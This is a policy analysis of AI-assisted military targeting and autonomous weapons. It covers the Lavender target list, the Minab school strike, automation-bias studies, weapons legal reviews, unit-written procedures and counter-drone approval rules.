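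Outsiders can't determine which account is accurate, because the officers are anonymous and the army hasn't released its procedures. The accounts may conflict less than they appear to. A database that compares sources could also produce a score, and officers with dozens of names to get through could spend 20 seconds on each even if a written rule requires an independent examination.

If the officers' figures are right, some simple arithmetic follows:

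| Calculation | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of 37,000 people | 3,700 people wrongly flagged | The error rate in the sample holds for the whole list |
| 37,000 checks of 20 seconds | About 206 hours of work | Somebody checks every name once |
| 37,000 checks of 20 minutes | About 12,300 hours of work | The same |
| 37,000 strikes killing 15 civilians each | 555,000 civilian deaths | The army attacks everyone on the list, and every strike reaches the lower limit |

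The 3,700 figure is a rough estimate. If the sample was 300 names, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. The estimate could be even less accurate if the army later lowered the required score, since the extra names would probably be less reliable. The figure also isn't a count of people killed by mistake, because nobody outside the army knows how many of the people on the list it attacked.

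A more careful check looks feasible. Fifty officers working eight-hour shifts could have spent 20 minutes on each name and finished in about a month. Whether 20 minutes would have been enough depends on what they had to look at. But a check that mainly confirms the target's sex can't distinguish a fighter from a man who shares his name or has inherited his old phone.

The last row of the table describes an outcome that never happened, and nobody suggests that the army intended it. It is included to show a gap in the rule, which limits each strike but not the total. This gap matters much more now that software can produce thousands of targets than it did when analysts found them one at a time.

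### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

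The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The site changed over several years, but the American target database didn't:

| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A fence goes up between the building and the base | Military facility |
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances are complete | Military facility |
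| 2018 | Satellite pictures show painted walls and a football pitch | Military facility |
| 2019 | The school is separate from the base | An analyst notes the changes, in a system with no connection to the main database |
| February 2026 | The school is open | Military facility |

The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" still labelled the building a military target when the coding reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The account of the analyst's note comes from the Bloomberg investigation, as summarised in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The summary also relays a report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite pictures, which did not show the school. Pictures from 2019 should have shown the football pitch, so either the pictures were older or nobody looked at them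 closely.

AI's part in the strike is disputed. Maven processed intelligence and helped to generate and rank targets, but The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting shows an AI system choosing the school by itself. Semafor's sources blamed human error, but officials from the Pentagon inquiry listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, as well as the outdated intelligence and the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

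The false label was years older than the war, and a staff working with paper files could have made the same mistake. AI seems to have contributed speed. A headquarters that can prepare 1,000 targets for one day will use more old entries from its database, and its analysts will have less time for each. But software could have caught the error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators saw the unconnected systems as a central failure, and that the military expects AI to close such gaps. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine.

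Most of the people whose job was to look for schools had gone. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine at the beginning of 2025, around when Hegseth dismissed senior military lawyers. Central Command's civilian-harm team is down to one person. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* takes these figures from The Intercept and also quotes a defence official's claim that Maven offers a "better layer of protection". The civilian-protection teams never reviewed the Minab site. We can't know whether a full team would have reviewed it among so many targets, but one person couldn't have reviewed them all.

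There is little public evidence for the official's claim about Maven. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The early tools were much cruder than today's, and harm could have risen for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that Maven makes strikes more dangerous. But it doesn't support the idea that software can replace the staff who left either.

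The Pentagon had apparently not released its findings by early December. Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command then kept it and restricted access to the interviews, even though commanders who were still launching strikes might have learned from them. The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that officials planned in October to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

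A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon still says the investigation is ongoing, so the 30 days might not start for a long time.

### When the software makes the first move

A new chapter in the US targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a future in which software initiates actions while people monitor it. In today's systems, "a human initiates actions", according to the passages NDTV quotes. The chapter adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may force the military to go further.

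The doctrine also warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on past attempts at automation adds that automation does not replace human thinking. Whatever tools they use, commanders remain responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area and for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement.

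Having a person monitor an action instead of starting it reverses what happens when nobody is paying attention. Suppose the software proposes a strike while the duty officer is on the telephone. If a person has to start the strike, nothing happens, but if the software starts it unless the officer objects within 60 seconds, the missile launches. Commanders using such a system would therefore have to add a fifth setting to the other four, specifying whether no response counts as approval or refusal.

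The sensible answer depends on the target. Shooting down a missile that will arrive in 30 seconds may have to go ahead unless somebody objects. A strike on a building that has been in the database since 2013 can wait while the officer makes a phone call. The doctrine leaves commanders responsible for both, but the published passages don't help them tell the two apart.

### How the limits fail

Commanders under pressure can loosen their limits. In December 2024, a New York Times investigation, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters*, reported that Israeli commanders issued an order within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on ordinary fighters. In earlier wars the limit had sometimes been five and only rarely ten or more. A limit per strike doesn't cap the daily total, and the day after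 the order the army added a ceiling of 500 endangered civilians a day across all strikes. It dropped that ceiling two days later. The army acknowledged changing its rules after the attack and said that its forces had consistently obeyed the law.

The law weighs civilian harm against military advantage, so a higher limit can be lawful, and an attack in progress can make some targets far more important. But a single number for every junior fighter has little to do with the advantage of killing any of them. That advantage also changes as the emergency passes, so an order that raises the limit could expire after 72 hours unless the same commander signs it again, with reasons. Staffs would find this a nuisance in the middle of a war, and the inconvenience is partly intentional.

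Checks can also become too short without anyone intending it. An officer can satisfy a rule that says "an officer must approve each target" with a glance, and busy people tend to accept a computer's suggestion. A better rule would name the facts the officer has to establish, such as who lives in the house and when somebody last saw the target there, and would require a source other than the one the software used. The commander could then cap the number of targets at what the available officers can check. Five teams working around the clock, at half an hour per check, could check 240 targets a day.

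Stale data got through at Minab even though somebody had anticipated the problem. The military's target-development platform displayed alerts telling staff to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. So there was an alert, but apparently no rule that made the recheck a condition of approval. One might read:

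> Nobody may approve a fixed target until an analyst has compared its database entry with pictures taken in the last 30 days. Only the commander of the whole operation may waive this, in writing, for one target at a time.

Analysts couldn't update all the entries before the war began, so this rule would have removed some targets from the first day's list. The commander could have put them back by signing a separate waiver for each one, including the building with the football pitch.

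## Procedures written by operators and their units

When a rule requires analysts to compare old database entries with recent images, the analysts usually decide for themselves which images to open, where to record the date, and what to do when the image server is down. Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to have procedures ready before they field an autonomous weapon, but procedures written in advance can't cover everything a crew will encounter, so units add their own.

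### What crews write

For the robot boat at the oil terminal, a crew's own rules might look like this:

| Type of procedure | Example | What it can quietly change |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Test the loudspeaker before sunset | Which checks happen, since a tired crew is unlikely to make one that isn't on the list |
| Mode-switching procedure | Tell the captain before switching from remote control to automatic firing | How often the boat picks its own targets |
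| Reporting format | Log the time and distance of each warning | What headquarters learns; a form with no box for near misses will collect very few |
| Local workaround | Turn down the radar's sensitivity when waves show up as boats | Which real boats the radar misses |

(The examples are invented.)

Mode-switching procedures need the most care because they can determine whether a weapon is autonomous. According to CSIS, a typical small attack drone in Ukraine has a crew of three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. Jamming can cut all of them off from the drone. AI-guided drones there are increasingly able to choose their own targets when that happens, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). The lost-link setting on such a drone is therefore a rule about the use of force. "Return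 home" and "continue attack" may be options in the same menu, and a crew short of drones has a reason to prefer the second.

### How a workaround becomes a rule

Suppose a rule lets a robot boat fire only if the officer of the watch has confirmed hostile intent within the last 15 seconds. The officers find this awkward because the confirmation keeps expiring while they are on the radio. One officer discovers that she can confirm hostile intent as soon as a craft crosses the boundary, renew the confirmation every 15 seconds, and cancel it if the craft turns out to be harmless. This saves her several seconds in drills.

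An operator mentions a trick at handover. A month later every watch uses it, and new officers learn it as the way the console works, though nobody has written it down. The log looks perfect because it shows a human confirmation for every craft.

Officers used to confirm a craft only after judging it hostile, but now they confirm it once they have noticed it. The boat then fires or holds fire according to its own settings for speed and course, unless somebody cancels in time. The commander never approved this arrangement and cannot learn of it from the log.

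Some workarounds are better than the procedure they replace. In early 2022 Ukrainian air-defence units still relied on a Soviet-style chain that sent radar data up to a command centre and orders back down. Russian jamming and the number of incoming threats overwhelmed it, and units waited for radio calls that never came. sUAS News' *How Ukraine Hacked Air Defense* (2026) describes how captains and majors began taking data from any source they could find, including civilian flight-tracking apps and volunteers' group chats. They were surely right not to wait. But a flight-tracking app shows only aircraft that broadcast their position, so an officer who treated an aircraft's absence from the app as a sign that it was hostile could repeat the Patriot crew's mistake with the Tornado.

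### The case for letting operators write

Operators see a failure first, often months before anyone else accepts that it is real. They also know how long tasks take, while a staff officer can write "verify the target by a second source" without ever having tried to do it in 40 seconds with gloves on.

Ukraine offers the best evidence for this argument. Revue Conflits' *CODE 9.2, Ukraine's laboratory of contemporary warfare* describes the 475th Separate Assault Regiment, which has its own programmers, mechanics and electronic-warfare specialists. A pilot who loses a drone to jamming can walk a few metres to a specialist and explain what was on the screen. The specialist then changes the antenna, software or flight settings, and the crew may try the result on its next mission. In a conventional army, the same complaint can take months or years to pass through the chain of command and a procurement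 office to the manufacturer.

Ukrainian crews also send videos of breakdowns directly to manufacturers over Signal or WhatsApp, and some makers put QR codes on their drones so that operators can reach the technical team. Frontline Robotics, which supplies more than 60 Ukrainian units, makes up to 20 small design changes a month, according to UNIAN's *Украинская компания Frontline Robotics меняет представления НАТО о производстве оружия*, a summary of a Business Insider report. The article also cites an estimate by Ukraine's Territorial Defence Forces that enemy countermeasures can make an excellent weapon useless in four to eight weeks. At that rate, a procedure that took three months to approve would be out of date before crews received it.

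A drone that works in one sector may be almost unusable a few dozen kilometres away, where the Russians jam different frequencies. An officer of the Azov corps quoted in TechRadar's *Cheap modified drones are hitting Russian logistics deep behind lines* concludes that every unit should have its own drone laboratory.

These accounts come largely from commanders and companies describing their successes, and they give no figures for mistakes. They also concern failures that a crew can see, such as a drone crashing. When a drone hits the wrong lorry, the video may look like a success, and the people who could report the mistake are dead. A unit that learns only from its own video will get better at hitting targets but not necessarily at choosing them.

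### Project Agincourt

The Pentagon wants to copy much of this. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon hopes to establish by 1 October 2027. One of its two leaders, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL senior chief, an enlisted rank, which puts someone with an operator's background near the top. The other, Owen West, ran the Defense Innovation Unit. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth's promise to let "warfighters and engineers and entrepreneurs" learn and adapt together.

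The project will move money and buying decisions closer to front-line units. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that realistic exercises and, where possible, combat will show which systems deserve expansion. In a letter of 19 October, covered by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser said that each theatre should be able to build its own mix of systems. The letter didn't say when the trials would start. A memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained set deadlines of 4 December for sending guidance to the forces and 7 January for choosing a commander. The project has no results to judge yet.

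Lawyers have no visible role in either model. The account of the 475th Regiment lists several kinds of technician but no legal adviser, although it covers only one regiment and lawyers may be involved higher up. According to National Law Review's summary, the memo that created Agincourt sets tasks on investment, manpower, force structure, a new way of buying and reports to senior leaders, but none on legal advice. The legal reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires may miss a setting that changes between missions.

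In *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, the retired Australian general Mick Ryan welcomes closer contact between junior units and companies but says it still needs safeguards against corruption. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch was more worried about civilians. In April, when Hegseth first told Congress about plans for an autonomous warfare command, she called for guardrails to ensure that forces assess proportionality and distinguish civilians from combatants, Common Dreams reports in *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

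A lawyer can't review 20 changes a month from every manufacturer, and most of the changes don't need legal review. A unit could sort them by asking only whether each one could affect who or what gets hit.

| Change | Does a lawyer need to see it first? |
|---|---|
| A better antenna | No, unless it lets the drone fly into an area nobody has assessed |
| A new battery checklist | No |
| Software that recognises lorries under camouflage nets | Yes, because it may also recognise farm lorries under tarpaulins |
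| A drone that carries on to its target when the link fails | Yes, because nobody can call it off |

(The changes are invented.)

The technician who makes the change would have to ask the question, so technicians would need an hour or two with a legal adviser beforehand, which seems a modest amount of time.

### Does the operator's check correct the machine?

Many operating rules rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. The officers who described Lavender sometimes spent 20 seconds on a name, but more time doesn't help much if the person tends to accept the software's output regardless, which psychologists call *automation bias*.

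Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge each one friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was said to have finished testing.

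In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. If so, a one-day familiarisation course might leave operators more trusting of AI than no course would, though the experiment compared different people and didn't train anyone.

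Skill also mattered, as people who got every practice picture wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure the advice's influence rather than how often it caused errors.

A newer study does measure error. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, wrong AI advice led cadets to switch to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the civilians. (The paper also gives raw rates of 3.9% and 9.0%. They are lower apparently because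 they include rounds in which the AI was right.)

This is encouraging, but the cadets didn't necessarily catch the other 92% of the AI's mistakes, because a cadet who had already made the same mistake had no answer to change and so didn't count as misled. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for this, but they say they can't prove that military training made the difference.

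The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. So a unit manual that exaggerates an AI's reliability could do the most harm among the conscientious people who read it. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures may themselves tell staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy deserves, and they would blame the organisation for the result, not the operator.

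Operators can also reject a computer's output when it is correct. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. A procedure that only tells operators to be suspicious of the computer would make this mistake more likely.

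### What the experiments can't show about combat

The experiments probably understate the problem, for two reasons. The cadets and civilians gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an officer working through a target list sees the software's answer first and may never form an independent one. The researchers also made the AI wrong in about half the rounds in which it gave advice. A system in service might be wrong one time in 20, which gives people good reason to stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate.

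Military operators, however, may check more carefully than the volunteers did, because they have a great deal at stake, whereas a student who misidentifies a drawing of an aeroplane harms nobody. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the tasks. The evidence for bias was much weaker or absent where experts did something close to their real work.

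Even the effect of time pressure is uncertain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which is about medical diagnosis, cites one study in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and another in which they relied on it less. The aircraft experiments couldn't measure what happens when software misses a threat and gives no alert, because participants had no chance to respond in those cases. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it provides little evidence about how people behave after weeks of night shifts at a radar screen.

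A unit could still borrow part of the design by hiding the software's identification until the officer has entered their own, and then showing both. This would add a few seconds per target, so it would suit strikes on buildings better than defense against incoming missiles. It would also leave a record of how often the officer and the software disagreed, and a month without any disagreements would be worth investigating.

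### What goes wrong when units write their own

Procedures written by separate units drift apart. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, by CSIS's count, and each unit may have its own habits with each type. If "hold" means "stay where you are" in one crew and "don't fire, but keep following" in another, the difference does no harm until a sailor transfers between them. Agincourt's plan to let each theatre choose its own systems is sensible for the equipment, but it makes such differences more likely. Units could vary their tactics freely and still share a few words and settings, such as the command to stop.

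Risky habits spread because they haven't failed yet. Suppose that early confirmation on the robot boat leads to a wrongful shooting once in every 1,000 uses. A crew that has done it 100 times has about a 90% chance of a clean record, and a crew with a clean record will honestly say that it works. If 20 crews do the same, the chance of at least one wrongful shooting among them is about 86%. Each crew's experience is evidence, but too little to reveal a rare disaster. Somebody has to add up the near misses from all 20 crews, which is possible only if the reporting form has a place to record them.

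Procedures can also shift responsibility to the most junior person. After an accident, headquarters may add a line to the checklist: "Operator confirms that no civilians are present." The operator has ten seconds and a heat camera that shows people as pale smudges. She ticks the box because the mission can't continue otherwise. If someone dies, investigators will find her tick, but perhaps not the name of whoever chose the camera or set the time limit. A good defence is to make whoever writes each check carry it out once, with the operator's equipment and time limit.

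Finally, a local lesson may never reach anyone who can change the rule. Ukrainian crews report to the manufacturer, who can replace an antenna but can't amend the rules of engagement. The manufacturer may also change the product for every customer at one unit's request, and the other units' commanders might not hear about it. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up a component of the planned American command. Those components could pass lessons between services if they are assigned to do so.

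A cheaper option is to put the same kind of QR code on the robot boat's console. Scanning it would send a message to the officer responsible for the 15-second rule, with a copy to the legal adviser. The watch officer who found the shortcut might then have used it to ask for 30 seconds.

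## Testing, approving and revising a draft

The watch officer who wants 30 seconds instead of 15 is asking someone to reconsider an approved rule. Whoever answers her needs to find the legal opinion, the test results and the software version tested, because the approval was based on them. The same three things show whether a new set of rules is ready.

### What a weapons review asks

A weapons review is a legal examination of whether a state could use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires one from any party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, "means or method of warfare". The reviewer must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a count of fewer than 20 countries known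 to carry out reviews.

The United States hasn't joined the treaty, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Its lawyers first ask whether the design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. A rifle can pass all three tests and still be used to commit murder, so the lawyers also look at how the force plans to use the weapon. They may recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement.

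In the US Army, the Judge Advocate General's national security law division conducts the legal reviews, according to *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a Lieber Institute article by two Army officers. Other countries use a committee or a single official, and Article 36 allows either. Buchan thinks even a battlefield commander could legally conduct a review with a legal adviser's help, but doubts the two would know enough about a complex AI system. They would need to consult the engineers, who may work for a company that wants to protect its trade secrets.

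### Why the reviewer should read the crew's checklist

Judging a weapon requires some idea of how people will use it, so the International Committee of the Red Cross advises reviewers to consider its normal or expected use. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) counts the tactics, techniques and procedures that crews will follow as part of that use. Buchan, however, would review a general method, such as attacking with swarms of drones, but not a unit's particular procedures.

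Governments also disagree about whether a reviewer should consider distinction, proportionality and precautions. The Netherlands would restrict or reject a weapon that its forces couldn't use in line with these rules. The United States holds that most weapons can be used well or badly, and that the user is responsible for using them well. Boulanin and colleagues find it questionable to separate an autonomous weapon from its use in this way, because its designers have already made part of the user's decision.

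They have the better argument, as the example of the robot boat shows. The crew's habit of confirming every craft at the boundary changed how the boat selects targets without changing its software, so a reviewer who looked only at the boat would have no reason to notice the change.

Some reviewers now give what practitioners call a "yellow-lighted" approval, which permits a weapon only under stated conditions. Goussac and Liivoja argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) that a good review has to identify such conditions, because the lawfulness of many AI systems depends more on the circumstances of use than on the design. A reviewer who sets these conditions is drafting operating rules. The rules do little good in a classified file, so someone has to copy them into the crew's procedures.

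The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its reviews leave out most targeting AI. Buchan argues that software such as Lavender is a "means of warfare" and needs a review under Article 36, even though people make the final decision. By the same reasoning, a program that only maps the terrain does not need one.

### Testing the rule as well as the weapon

A legal reviewer relies on test results, but the law doesn't specify how well a weapon must perform to pass. Boulanin and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time should pass, and the practitioners they consulted said it depends on the case. A miss rate that would be tolerable for a drone hunting tanks in a desert might be disastrous for a missile defence system. The miss rate also doesn't measure how often the weapon hits the wrong thing.

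It takes a lot of testing to show that a mistake is rare:

| Trials in a row without a mistake | Error rate that testers still can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(A weapon with the error rate in the second column would still have a 5% chance of getting through all the trials without a mistake. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use.)

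Most forces cannot afford 3,000 live flights, so they simulate most trials. Some states argue that simulation covers many more situations than physical tests can. But a simulation contains only what its builders thought of, and technical experts accept that no test can include every condition that might matter.

A drafter can test the written rule in much the same way as the weapon. For each sentence in the rule, a tester invents one case it clearly allows, one it clearly forbids and one borderline case, then adds cases in which two sentences conflict. The tester should work from the approved text, not from the code. If two other people, working separately, disagree about what the rule requires in a case, it's too early to test whether the software complies with it.

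After that, the software goes through the cases in simulation, and the crew does so in an exercise with realistic noise, fatigue and time limits. The simulation might show that the system stops when an operator presses the button, but only the exercise will show that the operator was holding a telephone in the hand needed to press it.

### Records that lead back to a rule

For Boulanin and colleagues, lawful use of an autonomous weapon presupposes that investigators can trace what it did to the people responsible. An investigator also needs to find the rule that allowed the strike, in the version that was in force at the time. A usable record of one engagement might contain this:

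| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Base procedure 4, third version, with the commander's signature |
| Software | Version 7.2, with a link to its test report |
| Settings | Automatic mode, threshold 0.90 |
| Mode change | Watch officer, by name, at 02:14:10 |
| What the system detected | Radar track and camera images |
| What the operator saw | A copy of the screen from 02:14 to 02:17 |
| Action | The system launched at 02:16:05, and the operator didn't stop it |

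(The engagement is invented.)

The copy of the screen would expose early confirmations like those on the robot boat, because an investigator could see that the officer had confirmed a craft when it was only a dot.

Blycha and colleagues propose an architecture, AULA, that would keep similar records. It would log each decision and approval against a named officer and record whether the AI model is fixed or changes between versions. A system could lose its authorisation after an unauthorised learning update.

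### When the software changes and the rule doesn't

At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks. The targeting software no longer recognises the tanks, so engineers retrain it, perhaps within hours. The update changes what the software classifies as a tank, which may now include a lorry carrying tyres to a farm. The written rule still says "attack tanks", so a lawyer who compares the text before and after the update will find nothing to object to.

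Software that learns during operations makes this harder, because there may be no update to announce. Several governments have said that a weapon must not learn to override the limits its commander set, but they have said much less about one that stays within those limits and changes how it identifies targets. Goussac and Liivoja add that AI can fail when conditions differ from its training data, and that an enemy can tamper with that data in ways ordinary tests won't reveal.

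Everyone agrees that a large enough change calls for a new review. In the US Army, soldiers who substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidate its legal opinion, and Directive 3000.09 has its own triggers for repeating the senior approvals. The disagreement is over smaller changes:

- Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. Software that defended a network would need one if engineers modified it to attack the enemy's network, but a lighter drone that used less fuel wouldn't.
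- Australia plans to extend reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service.
- The two Army officers want to keep reviews but move some of them closer to the fighting. A unit's own lawyer could write the first opinion, or headquarters could review the basic system and let lawyers in the theatre review changes to it. They also suggest a fast-track board, with AI helping to sort the cases.

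Buchan's test is sensible for the lighter drone, because the change is plainly harmless. It works badly for retrained software, because people usually have to test the new version to find out whether the change is material. Continuous legal review would not work well either, since no legal office could keep up with changes as frequent as those in Ukraine. A practical compromise is to rerun the tests after every software update and require legal review if the results change by more than a threshold that lawyers helped set.

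### Ten days for a legal review

In autumn 2026 the Pentagon tried to make approvals faster for one kind of system. Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone systems on 28 September. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted the department's summary, and ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* gives further details. The main changes are these:

- Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days "after receipt of necessary information".
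- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk".
- Approvers must make use of relevant approvals and test data from other services and agencies.
- Where tests suggest a low or manageable risk, approvers will grant interim or conditional approval while the longer paperwork continues.
- An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If nobody answers within 30 days, the requester tells the Secretary's office.

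The memorandum doesn't change the rules on when forces may actually use these systems.

A "corrected copy" followed, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it removes references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned-systems programmes. Under the first version, that lawyer would have helped coordinate a review before fielding and received completed legal reviews. The corrected copy drops the line about the fielding review and sends completed legal reviews to the General Counsel's office through JIATF-401's legal adviser. Vincent mentions no change to the 10 days. Under the corrected copy, officials must also record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction".

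Under the new route, a lawyer in the organisation responsible for speed sees each finished review early, which could help services reuse each other's work. The route doesn't authorise the lawyer to change anything, but a reviewer who has just found a problem may feel some pressure.

### The case for speed, and against it

The best evidence for speeding up the process comes from the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). It identified more than 20 documents on using counter-drone systems in the United States, some of which contradicted each other. The Pentagon's policy office and the services kept separate lists of the sites that the law allows them to protect with these systems, and the lists didn't match. A base had to buy and test a system before it could apply for permission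 to use it, and a large percentage of installations had no permission.

Delay can also kill people. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone struck an American operations centre at a port in Kuwait, killing six soldiers. One survivor put the site's fortification "in the none category", according to the Washington Examiner's *US troops detail chaos of deadliest strike on American forces* (2026). A site can lack defences for many reasons besides slow legal review, so the strike is better evidence of what is at stake than of what a 10-day limit would achieve.

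The main example against haste came three days before the Kuwait attack. On 26 February, the US military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reports that the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection. DroneXL (2026), citing The New York Times, says the agency hadn't told the Pentagon it was flying there. Two weeks earlier, another laser firing had led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to close the airspace around El Paso. Funk and Toropin write that this shot hit nothing, while DroneXL says it brought down metallic balloons.

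Bloomberg Government's *Drone-Destroying Laser Doesn’t Pose Threat to Planes, FAA Says* (2026) reported that the FAA and the Pentagon concluded in April that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. So a longer review of the weapon might have found nothing wrong with it. One agency had no dependable way to tell another about its flights, and an exercise with both agencies could have exposed that in an afternoon. In November five departments signed an agreement under which the FAA will quickly assess proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it isn't satisfied. The departments didn't publish the text, Vincent notes in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026).

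Ten days seems enough for a system that another service has already reviewed for a similar base. It is probably too short for new AI software if the lawyer has to learn how it works from a company's engineers. The words "necessary information" offer some protection, since the lawyer can say the ten days haven't started. But it is unclear from the published summaries who decides what is necessary, and a lawyer who keeps asking for test data may have the request recorded as a risk of inaction.

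The incentives also favor approval, because an official who refuses has to sign an explanation, while the summaries include no such duty for one who approves. The Pentagon could correct this by asking approvers to sign one paragraph naming the tests they relied on.

### Seven rules for guarding a base

Here is how the allocation might work at a hypothetical air base in the United States. Its counter-drone system has a radar, a camera and small interceptors that ram other drones. In manual mode, an operator approves each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches interceptors on its own while the operator watches and can stop it. A farmer next door sprays crops with drones, and the county sheriff uses one to search for missing people.

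Because the drones are uncrewed and the base has people on it, the system probably doesn't need the senior approvals in Directive 3000.09, but it still needs the legal review. The base must also be one of the sites the law covers.

The allocation below is an illustration built from the sources, not official policy.

| Rule | Drafter | Checker | Approver | Likely error if the wrong person drafts |
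|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area: engage only inside the line on the base map, which runs up to 600 metres beyond the fence | Base operations officer | Legal adviser and FAA | Base commander | The supplier uses the interceptor's full range, and wreckage lands on a main road |
| Hours: automatic mode only from 23:00 to 05:00 | Operations officer, with the control tower | FAA | Base commander | A lawyer chooses "sunset to sunrise", which in winter includes the evening flights |
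| Target class: small drones heading for the base that aren't on the day's list of authorised flights | Operations officer and legal adviser | Engineers, who confirm that the software can apply it | Base commander | An engineer writes "anything that doesn't answer a radio query", which includes balloons |
| Confidence threshold: a score of at least 0.90 | Engineers, who offer several settings with the mistakes to expect from each | Independent testers and legal adviser | Base commander | An operator lowers it after one missed drone, and nobody counts the false alarms |
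| Switching to automatic: the watch officer, if more than three drones approach at once | Operators | Legal adviser | Base commander | Headquarters reserves the decision for a colonel, who is asleep |
| Cease fire: stop if a crewed aircraft comes within 3 kilometres, if contact with the tower fails or if the operator presses stop | Operators and safety engineers | Testers and FAA | Base commander | A lawyer writes "when the threat has ended", which the software can't detect |
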